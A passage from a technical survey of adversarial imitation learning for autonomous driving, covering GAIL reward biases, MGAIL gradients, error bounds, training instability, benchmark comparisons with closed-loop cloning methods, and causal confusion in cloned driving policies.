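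The sign of the reward also affects what the policy learns. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that −log(1 − *D*) is never negative, so every additional step adds reward whatever the discriminator has learned. In Kuefler and colleagues' simulator, an episode ends early if the car collides, leaves the road or reverses. With *D* at 0.5, a crash at step 40, with 60 steps left, loses the policy 60 rewards of 0.69, or about 42 points. A policy trained this way may avoid crashes partly because of the rule for ending episodes, independently of imitation.

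The same bias can make a car delay its arrival when reaching the destination ends the episode. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from A to B to the goal, while an imitator goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. The best discriminator gives 0.5 for the leg from A to B, 0 for turning back and 2/3 for the last leg. With γ = 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour 2.44. The alternative reward log *D* is always negative, so it instead favours ending an episode quickly by any means.

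Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by treating the end of an episode as a state that the discriminator also scores. Orsini and colleagues tested this correction in tasks where episodes vary in length. Without it, −log(1 − *D*) did much better than the other rewards. With it, the advantage disappeared, because much of the apparent success at imitation had come from the bonus for surviving.

### Gradients through a simulator

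The policy update is hard because the objective depends on the policy's parameters θ only indirectly, through the states and actions that occur in the rollouts. If the simulator is a black box, nobody can calculate how a small change in θ would alter the later states. GAIL therefore estimates the gradient by trial and error:

gradient ≈ average of ∇_θ log π(*a* | *s*) × *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward that followed the action. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. In one rollout, the car may happen to brake slightly earlier and also happen to choose a better steering angle two seconds later. Both affect *Q*, and only many rollouts can separate them. According to Kostrikov and colleagues, GAIL may need 25 million simulated steps on standard robot tasks. At ten steps a second, that would be about 700 hours of driving. They reduced the number by an average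 factor of ten by reusing old rollouts.

The discriminator is a neural network, so its slope shows how a slightly different position or action would change its output. Ordinary GAIL makes no use of this slope. Baram and colleagues' model-based version, now usually called MGAIL, uses it with the help of two changes. The first concerns the random choice of action. If the policy draws actions from a bell curve with mean μ(*s*) and width σ(*s*), the same action can be written as

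*a* = μ(*s*) + ξσ(*s*)

where ξ is a random number that does not depend on θ. With ξ fixed, the action varies smoothly with θ. The second change is a differentiable formula for the next state, *s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*). The chain rule then carries the discriminator's slope back through the whole rollout:

d*D*/dθ = (∂*D*/∂*a*)(d*a*/dθ) + (∂*D*/∂*s*)(d*s*/dθ)

where d*s*/dθ contains the effects of all earlier actions.

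In the planner that Bronstein and colleagues trained with MGAIL, the next state is *s* + *a*, so moving the car back 20 centimetres in one step moves it back 20 centimetres in every later step unless the policy compensates. If having the car further from the pedestrian would raise the discriminator's output two seconds later, the gradient carries that information directly to every action in between. Their discriminator receives only the state, the policy's reward is log *D*, and they add a behavioural cloning term to the objective.

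Baram and colleagues had no such formula, so they had to learn *f* from rollouts. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) says that GAIL uses an approximate gradient in the original environment, while MGAIL uses the original gradient in an approximate environment. It adds that errors in the model can bias MGAIL's gradient enough to prevent convergence. *Dyna-AIL* (2019) notes that MGAIL still takes the states in its rollouts from the real environment and uses the learned model only for the gradient. This keeps modelling errors from accumulating in the states.

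Bronstein and colleagues' formula is exact for the simulated car, but it permits movements that no real car could make, so a real vehicle would need a separate controller to follow the planned positions. The formula also describes only the ego vehicle. If the other road users' movements are fixed in advance, the gradient captures how braking changes the car's distance from a pedestrian but not how the pedestrian would respond.

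On a simulated hopping robot with four demonstrations, Baram and colleagues report scores of 3,670 for the model-based method, 3,614 for GAIL and 51 for behavioural cloning. The gap between cloning and the other two methods depends on how researchers prepare the data. They usually keep only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make the task harder, and Kostrikov and colleagues remark that cloning is competitive with GAIL on complete demonstrations. Driving logs are complete and plentiful, so this result is weak evidence about cars.

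### Recovering a reward that can be reused

At the end of successful GAIL training, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and the reward is the same for all behaviour. If the road surface or the car's brakes then change, the discriminator cannot help to train a new policy. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) presented in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tries to recover a reward that remains useful. It gives the discriminator a fixed form:

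*D* = exp(*f*) / (exp(*f*) + π(*a* | *s*))

The policy's reward is log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which simplifies to *f* − log π(*a* | *s*). The formula already includes the policy's probabilities, so *f* still contains information about the expert when *D* reaches 0.5.

There is a further difficulty. Adding γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to a reward, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the best policy unchanged, so demonstrations cannot distinguish the two rewards. Under new dynamics, however, they may lead to different behaviour. AIRL therefore splits *f* into two parts:

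*f* = *g*(*s*) + γ*h*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*)

The part with *h* absorbs the ambiguity, and *g* is the reward to keep. Fu and colleagues prove that *g* equals the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the dynamics satisfy a further technical condition. Driving fits these assumptions poorly, because pedestrians are unpredictable and a driver's reward depends partly on actions such as harsh braking. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, AIRL did about as well as GAIL when the environment stayed the same and much better when it changed.

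AIRL's reward also corresponds to a different divergence. With a perfect discriminator, its penalty for a state that the expert never visits is unbounded, while the Jensen-Shannon penalty is bounded. Orsini and colleagues found that AIRL's reward worked best on demonstrations from artificial experts and −log(1 − *D*) worked best on demonstrations from people. They suggest that a bounded penalty helps when the agent cannot match a human exactly. They had human data for only two tasks, opening a door and hammering with a simulated hand.

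### Does the error grow only linearly?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, analyse GAIL as a member of a family of methods that compare the policy's own rollouts with the expert's. For this family they prove that

shortfall against the expert ≤ 2*T*ε

when the reward per step lies between −1 and 1. To define ε, take any function that the discriminator could represent, with values between −½ and ½, and compare its average per step under the policy and under the expert. The largest possible difference is at most ε. If the true reward, divided by two, is among these functions, the policy can fall short by at most 2ε per step, and there are *T* steps. The corresponding bound for methods that use only recordings is 2*T*²ε. With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.001, the two bounds are 0.2 and 20.

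This comparison makes GAIL look better than it is, because ε means different things in the two cases. In the earlier example, a policy errs with probability 0.001 per step and never recovers. Its error on the expert's data is 0.001, but its own driving differs from the expert's in about 4.9 of 100 steps, so GAIL's ε is about 0.049, which already includes the compounding. GAIL's advantage is that it measures this larger figure during training and trains the policy to reduce it. Swamy and colleagues themselves show that in tasks where a mistake is irreversible, keeping ε constant can require an error rate per decision that shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*. Driving is such a task when a car approaches a pedestrian too fast to stop.

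*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) gives a version of the bound for GAIL's own objective, assuming the best possible discriminator:

shortfall ≤ [2√2 *R*_max / (1 − γ)] × √(Jensen-Shannon divergence)

where *R*_max is the largest reward per step and 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of the horizon. With γ = 0.99, *R*_max = 1 and a divergence of 0.001, the bound is 8.9 out of a possible 200. Because of the square root, halving the bound requires a quarter of the divergence. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), who derive a similar result in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, say explicitly that it does not make GAIL better than cloning overall.

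Every version depends on the simulator, because the human's occupancy measure comes from real streets and the policy's from simulated ones. If simulated pedestrians never hesitate when a car comes close, a policy can match the human statistics in simulation and still behave differently on the road. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that Xu and colleagues' analysis of GAIL implicitly assumes known transition probabilities. This assumption is reasonable for a car's steering but not for the behavior of the people around it.

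The discriminator must also be able to represent whatever matters in the true reward. If its inputs omit the distance to a pedestrian, it cannot detect that the policy passes too close, and ε can be zero even though the driving is dangerous. A larger network with more inputs reduces this risk, but Xu and colleagues show that it also increases the error from estimating the comparison with limited data. Even when the discriminator has every relevant input, detecting a difference that appears only in rare crashes may barely improve its training objective, because the objective is an average over all steps.

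Optimisation is harder than in cloning. The bound applies to a policy that has nearly solved the contest with the discriminator, but training may not find one. Swamy and colleagues give an example in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With two actions and 100 steps, a method that matches whole rollouts must search among 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) sequences, while a method that works on the expert's states makes 100 separate choices between two actions.

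Finally, the recordings must represent the expert's behaviour well. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier* reports that GAIL's error shrinks with 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of demonstrations, compared with 1/*N* for cloning. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many demonstrations for GAIL and ten times as many for cloning. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) also describes adversarial methods as heavily dependent on the coverage and quality of the demonstrations. A simulator can take the policy into a situation that no human driver recorded, but the discriminator then has no human example to compare it with. It can still reward the policy for returning to familiar situations, which helps when the car drifts in its lane, but its output is unreliable when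 a pedestrian has already stepped out.

A strong argument for GAIL is that it avoids the exponential growth in error that Simchowitz and colleagues proved for learners that have only recordings. Its linear rather than quadratic penalty is no longer a strong argument, since Foster and colleagues showed that cloning can also avoid the quadratic penalty under suitable conditions.

### Unstable training and lost variety

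The discriminator and the policy train against each other, so the data for each keeps changing. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) lists three ways this kind of training can fail. It can diverge, cycle without settling, or end in mode collapse, where the generator produces only a few of the kinds of example in the data.

If the discriminator becomes too accurate early in training, it gives nearly everything the policy does an output close to 0. Outputs of 0.001 and 0.01 earn rewards of 0.001 and 0.01, so better and worse driving earn almost the same. An overconfident discriminator can also give poor behaviour an output near 1, which causes sudden jumps in reward, according to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025). An output of 0.999 earns a reward of 6.9, ten times as much as an output of 0.5. A discriminator with too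 little training gives noisy rewards, and the policy can exploit their errors, according to *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of language models. That study limits the size of rewards, keeps old examples in the discriminator's training data and updates the discriminator several times per policy update.

Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which precautions matter. Limits on how sharply the discriminator's output can change worked best overall, but ordinary techniques such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, were nearly as good. Without such regularisation, the discriminator did best with a learning rate several hundred times lower than the policy's. Ho and Ermon had suggested starting from a cloned policy to save time, but this helped very little in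 Orsini and colleagues' experiments because the untrained discriminator and value network quickly made the policy worse. Training on human demonstrations required more regularisation than training on artificial ones.

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training is worth the difficulty. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) compared several methods under the same conditions and advised readers to consider non-adversarial ones. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of those alternatives as mixed. It used a language model to invent and recombine reward formulas, and kept the formulas that produced policies closest to the expert. Training with the best formula was more stable than with hand-designed rewards, and produced better results on robot and game tasks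 outside the search. However, all the demonstrations came from artificial experts, which Orsini and colleagues found to be a poor guide to human data.

Stable training doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a tabletop ball game, GAIL trained without numerical problems and the discriminator's accuracy settled at 55 to 60 per cent, close to guessing, but the policy played badly. The discriminator had learned that experts stay near the ball, but it may also have distinguished the policy from the experts by the size of their movements alone. The study does not treat the failure as a basic limit of GAIL. Developers of a driving policy therefore still need to measure collisions and progress in closed loop, even when the discriminator's accuracy is close to 50 per cent.

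Mode collapse is harder to notice, because each episode can look human. Suppose half of all drivers wait at a particular gap in traffic and half go, while the policy always waits. The best discriminator outputs 1/3 for waiting, which gives a reward of 0.41. The reward for going would be far higher, because the discriminator's output would be close to 1, but the policy receives that reward only if it tries going. The entropy term in the objective encourages such trials. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* describes another remedy, which gives the policy a random code at the start of each episode and trains another network to infer the code from the driving. Different codes must then produce recognisably different behaviour.

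An ego vehicle that always waits may be acceptable as long as it eventually gets through, but simulated traffic needs some drivers who wait and some who don't.

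## Adversarial imitation tested on highways and city streets

Highway driving was the first serious test of GAIL on recorded traffic. It is easier than city driving because all the cars go the same way and nobody crosses the road.

### Ten seconds on a highway

Kuefler and colleagues used NGSIM, a public dataset with 45 minutes of traffic from each of two Californian highways. The recordings cover stretches of 500 to 640 metres, where traffic builds up from free-flowing to fully congested. The policy received its car's speed and lane position, plus distances and relative speeds from 20 simulated beams reaching up to 100 metres. It set the acceleration and turn rate ten times a second. The other cars repeated their recorded movements, except that a car about to hit the policy's car from behind could brake.

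Policies trained with cloning and with GAIL were each run 20 times from 1,000 recorded scenes, for ten seconds at a time. For about the first two seconds, a cloned policy stayed closest to the human's position and speed. Its errors then grew, and the cloned cars tended to leave the road. Only the GAIL policies and a hand-written controller stayed on the road for long stretches. GAIL also came closest to the human rate of lane changes.

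GAIL's steering was less convincing. On straight road, where a human holds the wheel still, the policy alternated between small turns to the left and right. This may be partly because the discriminator scored each step separately, and a single small turn looks ordinary.

The test favoured GAIL somewhat because it used the same simulator as GAIL's training. The collision rates are also hard to interpret, because the hand-written controller should not have collided at all, yet it did so about as often as the best GAIL policy. Kuefler and colleagues suggest that it collided because the replayed cars could not fully react to the ego vehicle.

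### Many imitated cars at once

A policy that drives well among replayed human drivers may drive worse among copies of itself. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, gave one policy control of more and more cars in the NGSIM traffic. The policy's position error rose quickly with the number of cars it controlled. Each car's small errors changed what its neighbours had to respond to, which added to the covariate shift caused by their own errors.

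To address this, they trained a single network on the experience of all the cars it controlled, adding ten cars every 200 rounds until there were 100. The error then rose much more slowly as the policy controlled more of the traffic.

They also added penalties to the discriminator's reward. The penalty was a fixed amount *R* for a collision or leaving the road, and half that for braking harder than 3 m/s². A smoother version began to penalise the car half a metre before the road's edge. The resulting policies collided, left the road and braked hard less often, as expected, since the penalties target these events. The cars also stayed closer to the human paths over 20 seconds, which is more informative because no penalty depended on those paths.

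A separate experiment showed how GAIL loses variety. It used a simulated oval track with four types of artificial driver, including tailgaters and passive drivers. Ordinary GAIL kept to a driver's style for about ten seconds, then drifted towards an average style. A version that first inferred the style from the driver's earlier behaviour had the lowest error over 30 seconds.

### Steering from camera images

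Couto and Antonelo (2021), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving on Urban Environments*, trained a driving policy on simulated city streets in CARLA. The policy received images from three cameras, its speed, the next point on the route and a command such as "turn left". The demonstrations came from a scripted controller rather than human drivers. The controller drove two fixed routes ten times each, one 100 metres long with a single turn and the other 2,500 metres long with four turns.

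On the short route, cloning scored 78.3 out of 80 and GAIL scored 80. On the long route, both GAIL and a mixture of GAIL and cloning reached the maximum of 760, while cloning alone reached about 174 and completed at most one turn on average. The mixture learned faster than GAIL alone. The policies drove the same route in training and testing, with no other traffic, and the cloned policy's training data included no artificial recoveries. The experiment shows that GAIL can learn to repeat a route from images, which is a much simpler task than city driving.

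*Hierarchical Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Mid-level Input Generation for Autonomous Driving* (Couto and Antonelo, 2023) trained policies in one CARLA town on about 36 minutes of demonstrations and tested them in another. GAIL working directly from the cameras completed 4 of 48 turns at junctions. With an additional network that converted the images into an overhead map of the road, it completed 47. A policy trained by behavioral cloning with the same kind of map completed 24.

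The form of the input therefore mattered at least as much as the training method. The difference between 47 and 24 also has more than one cause, because all the GAIL policies had a cloning term and a hand-written rule that encouraged slowing down in the last steps before a collision.

### A hundred thousand miles in San Francisco

Bronstein and colleagues ran a far larger test on recordings of real city traffic. They trained policies with cloning, MGAIL, or both, and in the combined version they weighted the adversarial losses twice as heavily as the cloning loss. In the main test, each policy drove for ten seconds from the start of each of 82,198 recorded segments, while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. The table gives the percentage of segments with each outcome for policies that received the route as an input.

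| Outcome | Replayed human | BC | MGAIL | MGAIL and BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 98.62 | 94.18 | 97.45 | 98.22 |
| Collision | 0.05 | 4.60 | 1.20 | 0.77 |
| Off-road | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Route failure | 1.07 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

MGAIL cut collisions to about a quarter of the cloned policy's rate, and adding the cloning loss cut them by another third. The combined policy covered about five per cent more distance than the human, so it did not avoid collisions by driving slowly.

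The policy's success rate is 99.6 per cent of the human drivers', even though it collided about fifteen times as often, because it left the assigned route less often. The comparison is misleading because a missed turn and a collision count equally as failures, although a missed turn usually delays a trip by only a few minutes.

At ten seconds per segment, a rate of 0.77 per cent means one collision for every 22 minutes of driving. The cloned policy has one in less than every four minutes. The other traffic was replayed, so these rates are more useful for comparing the policies than for predicting collisions on real roads. Even the human replay registered about 40 collisions, probably because the simulator represents vehicles by approximate boxes.

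The route input was essential. Without it, every policy failed the route measure in 9 to 10 per cent of segments. Adding the input also reduced the combined policy's collision rate from 1.25 to 0.77 per cent, but barely changed the cloned policy's.

### Routes the human did not take

A policy given the human's route may also infer that route from other clues, such as the movements of nearby cars. Bronstein and colleagues therefore selected 18,593 segments with at least two possible routes, such as going straight on or turning right, and gave the policy one that the human had not followed.

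The combined policy's success rate fell from 97.05 to 89.65 per cent, while the rate for MGAIL alone fell from 95.91 to 88.11 and the rate for cloning from 92.22 to 80.34. The combined policy's collision rate rose from 0.67 to 4.41 per cent, and the cloned policy's from 4.94 to 11.09. Log replay caused some of these collisions, but a gap remained when nearby cars could react.

On the new routes, the combined policy had no clear advantage over MGAIL alone in collisions or route failures. When Bronstein and colleagues varied the weights of the two losses, the best mixture for new routes gave more weight to the adversarial loss than the best mixture for recorded routes. Both findings suggest that cloning mainly helps in situations close to the recordings.

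### Finding the difficult segments

Most ten-second segments of city driving are easy, so Bronstein and colleagues trained a separate classifier to find the hard ones.

A planner first drove in simulation from recorded situations, and people marked when realistic collisions and close calls happened. Of the 145,000 simulated drives, 5,600 contained one. The classifier learned to give high scores to moments within three seconds of such an event and low scores to all others. Its training data were at least three months older than the data for the driving experiments, so it could not simply recognise test segments.

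The researchers then scored the whole test set and formed subsets by difficulty. The hardest contained 2,401 segments, about three per cent of the total. Every policy and the replayed human driving did worse on harder subsets. The policies trained with MGAIL beat the cloned policy at every level, with the largest lead on the hard subsets. MGAIL alone did about as well as the combined policy on the easiest segments, but worse on segments of average or high difficulty.

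This is the best evidence in the study that adversarial imitation helps where it matters most. But only 302 of the hardest segments offered a new route. At a success rate of 85 per cent, for example, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The classifier can also choose only among recorded situations, and it picks those that resemble ones in which an earlier planner got into trouble.

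Bronstein and colleagues did not run the policy on a real car. They write that any imitation model used for planning needs further safeguards to enforce constraints such as collision avoidance.

### Practice without a discriminator

In Waymo's comparison with cloning, MGAIL adds both closed-loop practice and a discriminator, and either could explain the fall in collisions. One way to separate their effects is to keep the closed-loop practice and replace the discriminator with something simpler.

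*Urban Driver* (Scheel, Bergamini and colleagues, 2021) trains a policy in a simulator built from recordings of human driving. The loss at each step measures how far the car's position and heading differ from the human's at the same moment. As in MGAIL, gradients flow back through the simulator to earlier actions. Each rollout has 32 steps, and the first 20 do not count towards the loss, so the policy learns from positions the car reaches after it has drifted from the human's path.

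The training data was 100 hours of driving in Palo Alto, and the test set was 3,600 sequences of 25 seconds each. The table gives failures per 1,000 miles. "Off course" means more than two metres to the side of the human driver's path. The second row is behavioural cloning with artificial examples of recovering from errors, similar to ChauffeurNet. The third row is a method that uses rollouts but does not pass gradients back from one step to earlier ones.

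| Training method | Front collisions | Side collisions | Rear collisions | Off course | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 79 | 395 | 997 | 1,618 | 3,091 |
| BC with artificial recoveries | 16 | 56 | 411 | 82 | 567 |
| Rollouts, no gradients between steps | 18 | 55 | 125 | 141 | 341 |
| Urban Driver | 15 | 46 | 101 | 97 | 260 |

Urban Driver, which trains in closed loop without a discriminator, removed more than 90 per cent of plain cloning's failures. Adding artificial recoveries to cloning removed more than 80 per cent without any rollouts. Nearly all the difference between the two methods is in rear collisions. Under log replay, following cars cannot brake, so one can hit the ego vehicle whenever the ego vehicle falls behind the human driver's timing. Urban Driver's loss penalises this delay, so its lead over cloning with recoveries may be smaller in traffic that can brake.

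The driving was also rough, with Urban Driver exceeding an acceleration of 3 m/s² about 637,000 times per 1,000 miles, compared with 93,000 for plain cloning. Jerky control therefore also occurs without adversarial training. Scheel and colleagues also ran their policy on a real Ford Fusion on a private test track with other traffic, where it stopped for a red light and then crossed the junction. They described examples but gave no failure rate.

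### One network, four training methods

*Urban Driver* has no adversarial method in its comparison, and its numbers come from different data and measures than Waymo's. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, provide a more direct test. Working mainly at Mercedes-Benz, they trained the same small network in four ways. The first was cloning. The second was AIRL, the adversarial method that tries to recover a reusable reward. The third, BC-RL, combined cloning with reinforcement learning on safety-related rewards. The fourth was their own method, which uses reinforcement learning with a reward for staying close to the human:

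reward = 0.7 × exp(−δ / 3κ) + 0.3 × exp(−|Δ*v*| / 4)

Here δ is the distance between the car and the human's position at the same moment, κ is the distance the human covered in the last step, and Δ*v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. A perfect match earns 1. With ten steps a second, a car that matches the human's speed but is half a second behind is five steps' distance away, so it earns 0.13 + 0.3 = 0.43. An episode ends with a penalty of 1 if the car collides, leaves the road or deviates too far from the human's speed.

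The table gives their scores out of 100 on two nuPlan test sets.

| Training method | Val14, log replay | Val14, reactive | Test14-Hard, log replay | Test14-Hard, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 53.64 | 32.36 | 17.06 | 19.50 |
| AIRL | 51.74 | 58.74 | 43.00 | 52.09 |
| BC-RL | 77.19 | 78.05 | 66.05 | 65.35 |
| Distance reward | 90.38 | 86.51 | 76.68 | 74.50 |

AIRL beat cloning in three of the four columns, but the fixed formula beat AIRL by more than 20 points in all four. On this evidence, a policy can gain a lot from closed-loop training, even without a discriminator.

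The comparison is weaker evidence against adversarial imitation in general. Canevaro and colleagues found AIRL unstable on nuPlan even after adding two standard stabilising techniques, so its scores may reflect failed optimisation more than how well a discriminator can judge driving. AIRL may also have been a poor choice for nuPlan's human demonstrations, because Orsini and colleagues had found that its reward suits artificial experts, whereas GAIL's usual reward works better with human data. On a small highway simulator with an artificial expert, AIRL did nearly as well as the distance reward. It crashed or left the road in 9.3 per cent of episodes, against 7.3 per cent for the distance reward and 48.7 per cent for cloning, though it needed three times as many training steps. Canevaro and colleagues did not test MGAIL.

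The penalty for ending an episode at a collision also contributes to the winning score, but it explains only part of the lead over AIRL. When Canevaro and colleagues stopped ending episodes at collisions, the reactive Val14 score fell from 86.51 to 79.14, which is still about 20 points above AIRL.

The cloning baseline is also weak. Flow Planner, a larger network trained in open loop, scored 90.43 on Val14 with log replay and 83.31 with reactive traffic. In ordinary conditions, DriveMLP, which trained in closed loop, did no better than Flow Planner with log replay and about three points better with reactive traffic. The benefit of closed-loop training was much clearer when the researchers added random errors to the steering and acceleration, as the theory of covariate shift predicts. DriveMLP's reactive score stayed above 82, while that of Diffusion Planner, another network trained in open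 loop, dropped to nearly 40, although its training data had included artificial recoveries.

DriveMLP still made serious mistakes, including late braking for obstacles, side collisions and turns that ended in the opposite lane.

### Turning rollouts into demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of rollouts, which takes a lot of compute when a simulator has to produce camera images for every step. *RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) avoids reinforcement learning. A cloned policy drives in simulation while guidance from the expert steers it towards good behaviour, and the rollouts become new demonstrations for ordinary supervised learning. According to the paper, this takes orders of magnitude less data than reinforcement learning.

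The method depends on the quality of the guided rollouts. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) points out that a policy can reach situations with little chance of recovery, where corrections can be unreliable. *OPTED* (2026) compares a variant of RoaD with its own method, in which the student drives without guidance. Both improved on further cloning with the same training budget, which *OPTED* attributes to the closed-loop rollouts. It also reports that the RoaD variant's rollouts stay close to the recorded path and that the variant's hand-designed targets are often unsafe or less than ideal. OPTED did better than the variant, raising one driving model's score from 26.5 to 41.8, though this was still low in absolute terms. In another test, the same model went from one infraction every 140 metres to one every 210.

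*RoG-DAgger* (2026) applies the older idea of asking an expert for corrections to a pre-trained policy in CARLA. Closed-loop driving improved, especially on long routes and in situations unlike the training data. The method needs CARLA to generate the situations that the policy's driving leads to, along with the matching camera images, so it cannot be applied directly to real recordings.

### What discriminators are still good for

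A reward based on distance works only if the recorded path remains a sensible target. Suppose the ego vehicle reaches the crossing a second earlier than the human did, and the pedestrian waits instead of stepping out. The human's recorded stop is then the wrong thing to copy. Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is not well defined when other road users react, and they train only with log replay. A discriminator compares the new situation with human driving in general, so it doesn't need a matching moment in the recordings and can rate both an early stop and a late one as humanlike if people do both.

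This flexibility matters most for simulated traffic, where many agents respond to one another and no single recorded path is correct. Adversarial imitation remains competitive there. In *DecompGAIL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified one reason why GAIL becomes unstable with many agents. A discriminator that scores a car using the whole scene may give a realistically driven car a low score because two of its neighbours are behaving strangely. Their version scores only how each car relates to the road and to each of its neighbours, not how the neighbours relate to one another. It also rewards a car when the cars near it behave realistically. The method achieved the best results on the 2025 Waymo benchmark for simulated agents.

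Success in that contest does not automatically carry over to the ego vehicle. A supplement to *RoaD* (2026) lists DecompGAIL among the leading entries, alongside rivals that use reinforcement learning to match the recorded traffic or raise the contest score. It describes them all as too specialised to transfer directly to driving from sensor data. The newer ego-vehicle methods in *RoaD*, *OPTED*, *RoG-DAgger* and *DriveMLP* all train on rollouts without a discriminator. Adversarial imitation also has little record on real cars. Scheel and colleagues knew of no such deployment in 2021, and Bronstein and colleagues still listed it as future work in 2022.

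## Causal confusion in imitated driving

Closed-loop training lets a policy practise recovering from its own mistakes. But a policy can also fail in situations that the recordings cover well, because it has learned to brake in response to the wrong cue.

Suppose every recorded driver starts braking 20 metres before a pedestrian and takes all 20 to stop. From 30 km/h, stopping takes nearly five seconds, or 72 time steps at 15 per second, and the car is already slowing down in all but the first step. A policy that brakes whenever the car's speed has just fallen therefore matches the human drivers in 71 of the 72 steps without using the pedestrian's position. When this policy drives, the car never starts to slow down, so the policy never brakes.

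Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on a signal that accompanies the expert's action in the data but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera image that includes a dashboard lamp, which lights up as soon as the driver brakes. A network can fit such data perfectly by braking whenever the lamp is on.

Covariate shift is a different problem. The speed-copying policy makes its first mistake 20 metres from the pedestrian at 30 km/h, a situation that occurs in every recorded stop. Its own driving takes it into situations that the recordings hardly cover only after that mistake. The two problems are connected, because falling speed would still predict braking well if a human were driving. More recordings of the same kind can fill gaps in coverage, but they also repeat the misleading link between falling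 speed and braking.

### More information, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues trace false signals to the previous state and action, which influence everything the policy observes now, including things the expert ignores. One example is a dashboard lamp that lights when the driver brakes. Switching the lamp on by hand and watching whether the driver brakes could show that it is a false signal. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can predict the results of all such experiments only if it has identified the right causes. Recordings alone may not be enough to identify them. On MountainCar, a simple task in which a car must climb out of a valley, a standard statistical test on the recordings missed the true causes because the past almost completely determined every variable.

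"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" added the expert's previous action to the input in MountainCar, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. Cloned policies with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score as policies without it, or never reached it. In Pong, the extra input reduced the error on held-out recordings but also lowered the score in play, so choosing a policy by an open-loop test would have selected the one that played worse.

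The same pattern appears in driving results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, which De Haan and colleagues reprint. Wang's team trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's past positions. The policy given past positions predicted held-out recordings better but drove only about half as far and collided about twice as often, though the collision counts varied widely.

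Kuefler and colleagues left the previous action out of their highway policies because they had found that policies came to depend on it and neglected the other inputs. Replacing it with random noise early in training did not solve the problem, and policies that received the previous action still drove worse than those that did not. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, a 2020 paper, calls this dependence the copycat problem.

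A planner trained by imitation can do well in open-loop tests. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes one with no perception, which used only the car's own state, its past path and a navigation command. It achieved competitive scores on nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings with a lot of straight driving. A planner of this kind failed on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA with more varied situations.

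### Cars that stop and stay stopped

A car stopped at a red light is nearly always still stopped a fraction of a second later. A policy that takes the car's speed as input can therefore learn to apply no throttle at low speed, and fail to pull away when the light turns green. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, call this the inertia problem.

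"Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving" reports tests of cloned policies trained in CARLA on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by a scripted expert. With more training data, a larger share of test episodes failed because the car stood still, making no attempt to use the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. Ten hours gave the best results in most tests, because the additional hours added little variety.

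As a remedy, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image. This encourages it to extract motion cues from the scene and rely less on the speed input. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets, from 54 to 56 per cent in regular traffic and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck.

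Reducing this symptom can make another one worse. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that a policy that applies more throttle gets stuck less often but drives faster, so it is more likely to hit other cars. Codevilla and colleagues saw a similar contrast between two networks that differed only in their random training seed. One collided with more vehicles, while the other often stopped when there was no threat and ran out of time. A low collision rate is therefore weak evidence that a policy has learned when to brake.

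### Hiding the signal

If the car's speed or previous action is removed from the input to prevent causal confusion, the network may learn to rely on a substitute. *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drones, reports that withholding the last velocity command made the policy rely on measured velocity instead.

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, left the car's speed out of the inputs to a planner for CARLA because in early experiments causal confusion outweighed the benefits. When they raised the speed limit from 50 to 120 km/h in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. They suggest that the network associates a high limit with a fast car that needs a long distance to stop. If the car is already moving slowly, it might then stop braking, or even accelerate, to match the pattern the network learned.

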